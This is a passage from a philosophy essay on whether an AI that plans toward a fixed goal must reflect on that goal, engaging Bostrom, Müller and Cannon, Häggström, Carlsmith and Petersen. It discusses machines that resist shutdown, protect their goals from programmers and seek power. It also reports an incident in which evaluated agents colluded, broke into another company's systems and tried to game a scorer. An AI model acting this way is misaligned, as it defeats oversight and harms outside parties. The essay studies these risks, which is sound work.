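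Ferrero allows something similar in the case of chess. Someone playing at gunpoint might make the same moves as a keen player, including the clever ones, without trying to win. He argues that she is still an agent, because pretending to play is also intentional. But a chess engine makes a strong player's moves without pretending or having an ulterior aim, so its success can't be explained as the work of an agent who is secretly pursuing something else.

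Ferrero and Enoch argue about whether the norms of agency have authority, not about which machines engineers could build. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* is likewise about what gives agents reasons. Bostrom directly addresses what engineers could build, and his argument doesn't rely on any view about inescapability. He calls the alien machine without beliefs or desires an "optimization process", a neutral term that leaves open whether the system is an agent.

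### What depends on the word "agent"

Philosophers disagree about how much an agent must be able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry reports that the standard conception explains action in terms of intention, but that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. A paperclip maximizer might therefore be an agent by a broad definition but not by Korsgaard's, though the choice of definition wouldn't change how many paperclips it produced.

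Bostrom argued that a system can fail to meet a philosopher's standard of rationality and still be very powerful. A Kantian definition of the will allows for such systems. Herman (2007) describes a rational will as "a power to effect the world according to reason", and argues that a free will must in some sense supply its own standards for action and choice to be rational. Bostrom could agree with this, since a machine needs only the power to affect the world to be dangerous.

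The Kantian has a stronger argument from explanation than from definitions. Suppose a woman spends five years building a house. She finds a new supplier when the old one goes bankrupt, turns down a holiday she would have enjoyed, and redesigns the roof when the rules change. We can explain why these actions fit together by saying that she decided to build the house and treats that decision as settling what to do. A Kantian could claim that any system with the same flexibility over the same length of time would need something that plays the same role as her decision. Saying that the system "optimizes" would then describe the result without explaining how the system achieves it.

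The claim that means-end reasoning requires reflective agency is partly plausible. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea distinguishes two kinds of account of what makes an AI system an agent. The first appeals to a pattern in the system's behaviour, while the second requires real internal representations of certain kinds. He notes that even the first requires some coherence between the representations. A planner couldn't run a paperclip business if it bought steel on the assumption that its factory was open and sold the machinery on the assumption that it was closed. It would need some way to keep its plans consistent as circumstances changed.

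A system can have coherent plans without endorsing the goal they serve. A planner with a fixed utility function would be coherent because it applied the same ranking of outcomes everywhere, and it would not need to judge whether that ranking was good. A system without a separate utility function would need another source of coherence, perhaps training on long tasks, and a Kantian might suspect that such training would give it something like a commitment to its ends. Even then, the commitment might be no more reflective than that of a single-minded stamp collector who has never wondered whether stamps matter.

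To rule out a mere optimizer, the Kantian would have to show that a system with a stable goal can't carry out a long plan unless it also judges the goal worth pursuing. Korsgaard's argument doesn't show this. It explains why it is a mistake to will an end and then not take the means, but a planner that reliably took the means would not make that mistake.

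## What an AI needs in order to threaten humanity

A machine that carries out long plans without judging its goal might still be too narrow to threaten humanity. Müller and Cannon suspect this of any system with only instrumental intelligence. Such a system could be superhuman within its frame, as the best chess programs are, but Müller and Cannon don't see how it would come to consider anything outside that frame.

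### How a chess program could leave the chessboard

Their word "frame" refers to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as a difficulty in using logic to represent the effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a robot takes a red object in the house, paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour again.

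The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* such rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that would be nearly 100,000 rules. Researchers later found shorter ways to specify that things stay the same unless something changes them, and the encyclopedia describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

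Philosophers took up the harder question of how a machine could know what is relevant to its task. Imagine a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew nearly as much as a person couldn't recheck every fact each time it moved its arm. It would have to recheck only the relevant ones, and these depend on what it is doing. It matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognizing the context lead to a regress, because the robot would need a broader context to tell which features of the first one were relevant.

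A chess program never has this problem, because its designers have decided in advance what can be relevant. Müller and Cannon therefore ask how such a program could become an existential risk. It doesn't even have information about what its own pieces look like, and making it better at choosing moves would only make it better at chess.

Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, which may take a lot of skill, but his problem of fighting and staying alive remains roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may realize that it is better to lose this battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that calling both "problem solving" misses this difference, and that an AI would need the general's kind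 of ability to threaten humanity's existence.

They are probably right about that, at least for an AI that has to overpower people who are trying to stop it. But the general gives up the battle only because that helps to win the war. She revises an instrumental goal and keeps her final one, never asking whether the war is worth winning, and generals have done this very well in the service of terrible causes.

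Another of their examples comes closer to reflection on ends. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She is asking what the game is for, while the general didn't ask what the war was for. The example shows that people can have both abilities, but not that a machine would need the adult's to have the general's.

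### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's (2008) chess-playing robot seems to have no difficulty acting outside the game. He claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the reasoning with a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. Like the paperclip maximizer, the robot therefore has reasons to stay running and to protect its goal, and it would resist even being made to play checkers as well. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and lessons.

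The robot in this story does think about its own goal. Omohundro expects such systems to model themselves precisely, especially their utility functions, so that they can redesign themselves to serve those functions better. He calls the utility function the most precious part of the system. But the robot studies its goal in order to protect it, and never considers whether chess is worth pursuing at such lengths.

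*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of possibilities its designers told it to search, which contains only chess positions. No legal move protects the program from being unplugged, so with more computing power it would only search more chess positions. If the designers extend the search to actions in the real world, the program may well find the harmful ones, but then Omohundro has assumed what he needed to prove. The post adds that people who taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it killed its opponent.

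This is a good objection to the idea that an ordinary chess program would become dangerous if it were powerful enough. But Omohundro's reasoning starts with a robot that can already predict what will happen if someone unplugs it. He shows what a planner that understands the wider world would have reason to do, but doesn't explain how a narrower planner would gain that understanding.

The remark about the drone is also a concession that people could build a machine with a very narrow goal and a very wide range of actions. Such a machine wouldn't have to escape from its frame, because its designers would have given it a wide one from the start. They would often have good reasons to do so. A program that runs a factory is more useful if it takes electricity prices, strikes and late deliveries into account, and a program that can do that can probably also work out what would happen if its owners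 shut it down.

A follower of Dreyfus might doubt that any machine could cope with so many kinds of fact. If that doubt is correct, the risk argument would fail because nobody could build the machine, reflective or not. According to the encyclopedia, much of the philosophical problem's importance comes from an older approach to AI, in which a machine stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Some philosophers argue that the problem also arises for neural networks. But people also overlook relevant facts, and a machine could be more dangerous than people without solving the problem perfectly.

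### Three capacities for gaining power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more precise account of what a threatening AI would need. He focuses on systems with three capacities:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
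- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner on this account because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to winning. It has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game. Writing an excellent business plan when asked doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner. To count as one, it would have to choose its words to promote some objective of its own.

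Carlsmith tries not to rely on the idea of a machine that maximizes a utility function. An agentic planner's objectives may be complicated, may vary with circumstances, and needn't appear anywhere in the machine as an explicit formula. So finding the paperclip maximizer unrealistic isn't enough to refute his argument.

Müller and Cannon would presumably agree that a threatening AI needs something like strategic awareness, since the chess program lacks it. But none of the three capacities includes evaluating final ends. A strategically aware machine can work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, but Carlsmith doesn't require it to have a view about whether its objectives are worth pursuing.

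Leaving reflection off the list doesn't prove that a machine could do without it. A job advertisement for a translator may not mention reading, but the translator still has to be able to read. Müller and Cannon hint at such a dependence when they mention the concern that a superhuman planner would have to understand agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections. But an AI could use its knowledge of people's ethics only to predict their behavior, and it isn't clear why it would have to apply the same kind of reflection to its own objective.

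Carlsmith also doesn't require superintelligence. Dung similarly says in a footnote that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains. This matters because a superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would presumably be good at ethics, whereas an AI far better than any person at hacking, engineering and persuasion might be a poor moral philosopher.

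Carlsmith says that some AIs with all three capacities might not be very threatening to humanity, because the conditions he chose are closer to necessary for danger than sufficient. He also says that many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness. An economy might therefore automate a great deal of work with narrower systems. Carlsmith considers confusion about concepts like planning and agency one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

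*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents Carlsmith's premises alongside a shorter list of its own: situational awareness, misaligned goals and power-seeking. An AI has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This is a kind of self-knowledge, but an AI could have it without reflecting on whether its goals are worth pursuing.

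In 2021, Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Five years later, many AI agents went well beyond the task they were given.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own at a computer. Two staff members from METR, which tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

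METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another without authorization, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had given the agents computer security exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Many agents with an impossible exercise looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI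 hadn't set up that check.

The incident bears directly on Müller and Cannon's question about frames. Each exercise allowed the agent to attack one specified target, but the agents treated another company's computers as relevant to passing. METR found strong evidence that they often recognized when they were doing something unintended. A chess program can't do anything like this, but Omohundro's robot does when it decides that robbing a bank is relevant to chess. For most of the agents, the wider view didn't lead to better conduct. Some expressed ethical hesitation, and METR quotes one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part, but such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did.

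This incident supports only limited conclusions. The agents could express ethical doubts, so it doesn't show that a machine incapable of reflection could have done what they did. Some knowingly risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others, and 21 of the 100 sampled agents mentioned helping their peers or something similar, so they didn't behave like simple maximizers of their own scores. The exercises were also already about breaking into software, and moving from an authorized target to an unauthorized one is a much smaller shift than moving from a chessboard to a power station.

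The evidence about motives is also fairly weak. The investigators had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read and classify them. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. One of the two models involved in the attack did most of this reading, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account. OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

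### From catastrophe to extinction

Müller and Cannon can accept everything in METR's report. An attack on one company is very far from human extinction, and they already grant that instrumental AI might cause a catastrophe. The agents also weren't hard to stop. Many of them stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some of those just told the others that their access no longer worked. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives one investigator's personal view, calls the incident "a major warning shot", but that is a judgement about what more capable systems might do.

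Müller and Cannon concede that a merely instrumental AI could cause a catastrophe, so they need a reason to think it couldn't cause an existential one. Their position holds if posing an existential threat requires reflection on ends, but it is much weaker if that requires only more of the abilities needed to cause a lesser catastrophe.

One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The next is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Someone could easily accept the first premise and reject the second. In discussing the second, Carlsmith considers matters such as how quickly AI improves, whether early accidents serve as warnings, and whether different systems compete for power, none of which concerns whether an AI examines its final goals.

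Carlsmith sees a gap in how easily the harm can be contained, as well as in its size. He argues that harm from AI systems that don't seek power is easier to contain, because it is limited by the power they already have and they won't fight to keep it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up, as an AI that sought power would be.

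Suppose an AI cuts off a continent's electricity. If it has no plan for how people will respond, engineers can repair the grid. To keep the power off permanently, it would have to predict and prevent the repairs, then deal with governments and armies, perhaps for years. That would take a much better model of the world and much more ability to act on it. But these are still problems of predicting what people will do and stopping them, and it isn't obvious that solving them would require the AI to consider whether the electricity should be off.

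A narrow system could also do enormous harm if people gave it enough power. If commanders let a missile-warning program launch weapons by itself, a single misread radar signal might start a nuclear war. The program wouldn't need to have a wide view or seek power. Müller and Cannon would reasonably call this a misuse of instrumental AI, and a nuclear war might not end humanity. Still, the amount of harm depends on the weapons and hardly at all on how much the program understands.

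Müller and Cannon's best response is that a struggle against all of humanity would be far more open-ended than an attack on one company. Nobody could list in advance everything that might become relevant, so an AI would have to keep changing its frame, like the general. Perhaps nothing could do that indefinitely without also coming to question what it was fighting for. If so, a large enough difference in scale would bring reflection with it. But that would have to follow from how wide-ranging planning works, because the size of the harm doesn't establish it.

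## Whether wide-ranging planning leads to questioning one's goals

A machine fighting all of humanity would have to keep noticing new facts that affected its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon's dilemma depends on the claim that such a machine would also come to question its goal.

### The Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo, which they call AlphaGo+++. It has superhuman instrumental intelligence and its goal is to win at Go. They list 14 thoughts that it might have. As they understand the risk argument, the first four have to be accessible to the machine and the other ten have to be inaccessible. The accessible thoughts include these:

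- I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to get the money.
- I cannot win if someone turns me off.
- I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances of winning.

These are among the thoughts that the machine supposedly can't have:

- It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
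- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.
- Some goals are better than others.

They write that the line "seems to be arbitrary". A machine that realizes it can't win while switched off is already thinking about more than the board, and they see no reason why its realizations should stop before it sees that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

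If a Go champion planned a bank robbery in detail and it never crossed her mind that robbery was wrong, we would want an explanation, because she grew up among people who praised and blamed her and she cares about many things besides Go. It isn't clear that the same omission would need explaining in a machine without that history.

The charge of arbitrariness also doesn't specify what the thoughts must be relevant to. Suppose the machine estimates that it has a 90% chance of winning if it plays normally and a 95% chance if it bribes its opponent. If someone switches it off, the chance falls to zero, so the machine has to take the switch into account when it searches for ways to win. The thought that bribery is dishonourable changes neither estimate, unless it helps to predict whether the opponent will take the money. For a machine that chooses by these estimates, whether a thought affects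 its chances of winning is a principled test of relevance.

Müller and Cannon drew this line in a somewhat different place. Their second list includes the thoughts that world domination may involve suffering and that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Knowing about the suffering and the pain would help an AI predict how people would resist, even if it never regarded either as a reason to stop.

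The first list also contains a "should", since the machine thinks it should kill all humans. But it could drop that word and think only that killing everyone would improve its chances, without changing its plan. Dropping the "should" from the thought about stabbing, however, would leave only a fact about pain.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that "accessible" can mean two things. A proposition is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can think about whether it is true. It is strongly accessible if the AI can also conclude that it is true.

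He thinks all the thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since it can consider anything that people can. He also thinks the risk argument doesn't require any of them to be inaccessible in this sense.

Strong accessibility is different because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions. In his example, a more intelligent agent may be less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, simply because that is false. If the Go machine never concludes that it is better to keep a promise, its intelligence might likewise be the reason, depending on whether that proposition is true.

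Häggström argues that for the Go machine, whose only goal is to win as many games as possible, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans would leave the number of wins unchanged, its utility is exactly zero, and the claim that it has negative utility is false. Likewise, "better" means leading to more wins, so keeping a promise is no better than breaking it if the machine wins equally often either way.

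He also rejects the distinction between instrumental and general intelligence. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample. Even a paperclip maximizer that bargained away its goal would do so because the bargain produced more paperclips.

On this view, people change their goals because they don't know clearly what they ultimately want, not because they are more intelligent than the Go machine. They try one aim after another until something suits them. The machine's goal is already clear, and Häggström compares its dedication to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The example is awkward because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, but it does show that someone able to think about other things can still be single-minded.

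### Whether "better" means "better for winning"

Häggström discusses five of the 14 thoughts, and none of the five directly compares goals. If we apply his reading to some of the others, a few of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts turn out to be true.

| Thought | If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go" |
|---|---|
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | False, because only wins count |
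| Some goals are better than others | True, because studying openings leads to more wins than collecting stamps |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Probably true, because a machine that sometimes tried to lose would win less often |
| Maximal overall utility is better than minimal overall utility | True, because many wins are better than few |

On Häggström's reading, the machine could therefore say "Some goals are better than others" and mean something different from what Müller and Cannon meant, which was that winning at Go might itself be a poor goal.

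It also doesn't match how people ordinarily use "better". A man who cares only about money can say, "I would make more by lying, but it would be better to tell the truth." He may be mistaken, but he isn't contradicting himself. He would be if "better" meant "more profitable" whenever he used it. By Häggström's own account of weak accessibility, the machine can consider the thought in the sense people intend. If there is a truth about which goals are better in that sense, a superintelligence should be unusually good at finding it. The comparison with green cheese holds only if there is no such truth.

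In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader defends a similar view with an example from Stuart Russell. Players of suicide chess try to lose their pieces, so a move that would be terrible in ordinary chess may be excellent there. The reader adds that nobody can find out what their goal is from the laws of physics. This explains well why the quality of a move depends on the player's goal, but it doesn't show that the quality of a goal always depends on some further goal.

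Müller and Cannon consider whether the risk argument could rely on that last claim. If one utility function can be better than another only by the standard of a higher goal, then no agent, however intelligent, can really reflect on its final goals. They object that defenders of the risk argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption. They also think the assumption would prevent people from even discussing whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical that there are objective moral truths, yet he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day.

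Häggström has a stronger reply, which doesn't depend on the meaning of "better". Suppose we define negative utility without mentioning Go, for example as an increase in violations of the Ten Commandments, or a decrease in pleasure minus suffering in the world. The machine could then easily conclude that killing all humans has negative utility. He expects it to react with something like "Yes, but so what", because its goal is to win at Go, not to uphold the Ten Commandments.

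This reply shifts the dispute from which thoughts the machine can have to whether a thought of this kind would change what it does. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent. He also admits to "a bit of circularity" in his argument that a machine that gave up paperclips for a worthier goal would never have been a true paperclip maximizer, since the argument assumes that such a machine can have a stable final goal.

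His claim that all intelligence is instrumental has a similar weakness. Whenever an agent decides that its goal is worthless and drops it, we can say that it must have had a deeper goal, such as pursuing whatever is worthwhile. Its reasoning then counts as instrumental, but it is still the kind of reflection Müller and Cannon had in mind. Calling the reasoning instrumental therefore doesn't show whether a capable planner would reason that way.

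Müller and Cannon still need a reason why planning would lead a machine to question its goal. One possible reason is that most goals, unlike winning at Go, are vague, so nobody can plan for them without first thinking about what they are.

### Making a vague goal definite

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s that cost about half a billion francs. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without stopping or changing. Someone who spends hours in traffic might well say that the government should build it. Millgram writes that the right answer is "build what?" Nobody could ask suppliers to bid on a part until the designers had decided what they wanted.

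Specificationists hold that some practical reasoning consists in making a vague end more definite in this way. They often draw on Aristotle, who described deliberation as about what is "toward the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, says this phrase can cover both a means that brings about a settled end and a constituent of the end, whose existence already counts as achieving the end in whole or in part. For example, a taxi may be a means to a pleasant evening with friends, but the conversation at dinner is part of the evening. According to Wiggins, Aristotle regarded finding and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem.

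Specifying an end is reasoning, and not just picking, only if there are better and worse ways to do it. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) presents specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to finding means to an end. He points out that the ends people start with need not apply without exception to every possible act. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that a person should specify an end so that it fits best with all her other ends. A woman who wants a successful career and a close family might decide that, for her, a successful career is one that leaves her weekends free. She has a reason to make her career goal more definite in this way, because it then fits better with her goal of a close family.

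Agnes Callard argues that Aristotle, like Hume, thought a person's end had to stay fixed during deliberation. She compares deliberation to constructing a square inside a circle, where the geometer has to follow the rules that make the result a square. By contrast, *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. If they are right, a machine that only calculates means isn't engaged in practical reasoning, though the means it calculates could still be lethal.

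### An assistant that has to keep a patient well

According to Daniel Russell's *Phronesis and the Virtues* (2014), Aristotle describes decision-making as having three parts: an indeterminate end, specifying what that end amounts to in the case at hand, and working out effective means to it. Suppose a hospital tells an AI assistant to keep a patient well. She is 84 and has advanced cancer. With more chemotherapy, she would probably live for five months, but she would be comfortable for only one. With strong pain relief and no chemotherapy, she would probably live for two months and be comfortable throughout. Comfort and survival both seem to be parts of being well, and here they conflict.

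The assistant might have to work out several things:

| Question for the assistant | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Which drug relieves her pain with the fewest side effects? | Finding means |
| How long would she live with and without chemotherapy? | Finding means |
| Is freedom from pain part of being well? | Specifying the end |
| How much comfort is worth an extra month of life? | Specifying the end |
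| Does being well, for her, include being alert at her grandson's wedding? | Specifying the end |
| Which dose would keep her comfortable and alert that day? | Finding means |
| Is it worth keeping her well at all? | Evaluating the end |

Questions about how to specify the end are a real problem for the idea that a planner only looks for means. However accurately the assistant predicts what the drugs will do, its predictions won't settle how much comfort should count against survival. But it can answer these questions, and work out in great detail what being well means for this patient, without asking whether it should keep her well.

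One way for a machine to specify an end is to treat it as something to learn. Bostrom discusses a model of this kind, based on work by Daniel Dewey, which Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, also considers. The machine has several candidate utility functions $U_i$. For each outcome *o*, it estimates the probability that each function is the right one, and takes a weighted average:

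$$\bar{U}(o) = \sum_i P(U_i \text{ is right} \mid o)\,U_i(o)$$

Suppose the assistant has two candidates. One counts only the patient's comfortable months and the other counts every month she lives. Chemotherapy scores 1 on the first and 5 on the second, while pain relief alone scores 2 on both. If the first function has probability *p* of being right under either treatment, the average score for chemotherapy is:

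$$p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

Pain relief always scores 2, so the assistant should prefer it only if *p* is above 75%. If *p* starts at 50%, chemotherapy scores 3 and the assistant prefers chemotherapy. Suppose the patient then says she can't face any more nausea, and the assistant raises *p* to 90%. Chemotherapy now scores 1.4, so the assistant recommends pain relief instead.

The assistant has changed its view of what to aim for, for a good reason. But it needed what Bostrom calls a value criterion, a standard for which utility function is the right one. If the criterion is what the patient wants, her remark about nausea is evidence of what she wants. A machine whose criterion was what a dictator wanted could use the same method to find out whom he wanted dead. It would be reasoning about its goal without ever asking whether that goal was worth having.

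People can also think carefully about what a goal means without questioning the goal itself. An official ordered to rid the country of traitors has to decide who counts as a traitor. The official may think carefully for years about whether to include a man who sold bread to the rebels, or someone who only failed to report him, without questioning the order.

A supporter of Müller and Cannon could reply that specifying an end and evaluating it overlap. When the assistant decides that comfort matters more than three extra months of life, it comes close to thinking that some things are more important than winning. I think this is right for a machine with several final ends, because it can use some of them to question another. But it would still be judging its ends by one another, such as survival by comfort. If all its ends were bad, it might reconcile them into one coherent bad plan.

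Richardson believes that rational deliberation can extend to a person's ultimate end, but he also considers the practical objection that people don't bother to take it that far in ordinary life. If the objection is correct, much human planning happens without the questioning of goals that Müller and Cannon expect from a planning machine.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen thinks that the need to specify goals could lead a superintelligence to ethics. He points out that even "maximize paperclips" is vague. It leaves unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy they would snap at once. It also leaves unclear whether something would still be a paperclip if the machine had turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less of a threat.

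The designers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal. This raises a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, then the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still treats this as one of three particularly philosophical problems for teaching values to machines.

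Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. A machine seeking coherence tries to make its possible goals, plans and beliefs support one another. Coherence can rule out a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long, but Petersen thinks coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself.

He accepts that coherence may not be enough for ethics. As the philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in response to Korsgaard, there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. Petersen therefore adds some claims about what a superintelligence would believe:

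1. A coherent plan has to fit the goals of the agent's future selves, or the agent will end up working against itself.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
3. The machine must also see that its designers aimed it at their goals, as it aims its successors at its own. Their goals are therefore at least highly relevant to what its goal is.
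4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and the goals of other people.
5. The machine will therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

Petersen presents most of the argument as following from things Bostrom accepts, but he adds the idea that the machine would look back to its designers' goals. A machine trying to find out what its designers meant by "paperclip" would plausibly do this, and would probably conclude that they wanted useful paperclips. But it could know what they meant without adopting it as a goal, just as someone raised to take over the family shop can understand exactly what her parents wanted and still become a dentist.

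The step from the designers' goals to everyone else's is harder to accept. Caligula could learn that there are no sharp boundaries between persons and still want all of them to suffer. Coherence might even give a machine a reason to ignore other people's goals, since billions of people want incompatible things and including them would create far more conflicts to resolve. Petersen expects the machine to handle these conflicts as it handles those among its own aims. That may explain how it could include everyone's goals, but it doesn't show that leaving them out would be incoherent.

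A machine also probably does not have to reason its way to a complex goal, although Petersen says that learning final goals amounts to reasoning about them. A spam filter can learn a complicated distinction from thousands of examples without considering what ought to count as spam. Training might similarly leave a machine with a settled tendency to count some things as paperclips and not others. Its goal would then be complex, but little of that goal would be left for the machine to specify.

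Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough that the machine doesn't need to learn them. If designers could define a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, his argument would not rule out a superintelligence that set out to make as many as possible. He doubts that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal, but he isn't sure. Winning at Go looks like a goal of this kind, because the rules determine who has won. So even if Petersen is right about vague goals, his argument may not apply to Müller and Cannon's own example.

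Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his conclusion depends on several claims all being true. He agrees with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

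## Reflecting on a final goal and keeping it

Petersen's argument allowed for goals so definite that a machine would have nothing to learn about them. Bostrom and Häggström expect that a paperclip maximizer with such a goal would normally keep pursuing it after considering whether to do so.

### Judging a goal by the goal itself

An agent choosing between goals needs a standard by which to compare them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. While it wonders, it still has its old goal, so he thinks it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips. For each goal *G* that it might adopt, it calculates:

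$$EU_{\text{now}}(G) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{adopt } G)\,U_{\text{now}}(o)$$

This is the usual expected-utility calculation, with adopting a goal as the action. $U_{\text{now}}$ is the utility function the machine has while it is deciding. Suppose it expects these results over the next ten years:

| Choice | Paperclips | Hectares of forest left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 100 million | 200 |
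| Change to preserving ecosystems | 3 million | 5,000 |

A machine that already wanted to preserve ecosystems would prefer the second row. The paperclip maximizer counts only paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would also give up some paperclips to stop anyone else from changing that goal. If its programmers had a 50% chance of rewriting the goal, it would expect to lose 48.5 million paperclips, so it would give up any smaller number to be certain of stopping them.

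This is the reasoning behind goal-content integrity. Bostrom thinks that for software this motive is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as the other copies have the same goal.

The machine in this example could understand ecosystems better than any biologist and consider every argument for saving them. It would still keep its goal, because none of those arguments shows that changing the goal would produce more paperclips.

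### When changing the goal produces more paperclips

The same calculation can favour changing the goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. It captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise.

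Suppose the maximizer thinks it has one chance in a thousand of escaping and making $10^{18}$ paperclips if it refuses. Refusing is then worth $10^{15}$ paperclips on average. If it is 90% sure that the stronger AI will keep its word, obeying is worth $9 \times 10^{16}$, 90 times as many. It therefore rewrites its goal. From then on, it would judge any proposal to go back to paperclips by how that would affect ecosystems.

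Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not under the newer functional decision theory, which is partly meant to protect agents from such blackmail. If the stronger AI could predict that the maximizer would never give in, it would have less to gain from threatening it.

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may change its own final goal:

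- **Social signalling:** Others can see the agent's goals, and it wants to make a particular impression. For example, it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that others will trust it with a deal.
- **Social preferences:** Others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals:** It may have the final goal of becoming an agent that is moved by compassion.
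- **Storage costs:** Part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory and be very unlikely ever to matter.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the social cases. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce a better outcome by its current one. This will usually require that the agent cares how other agents treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

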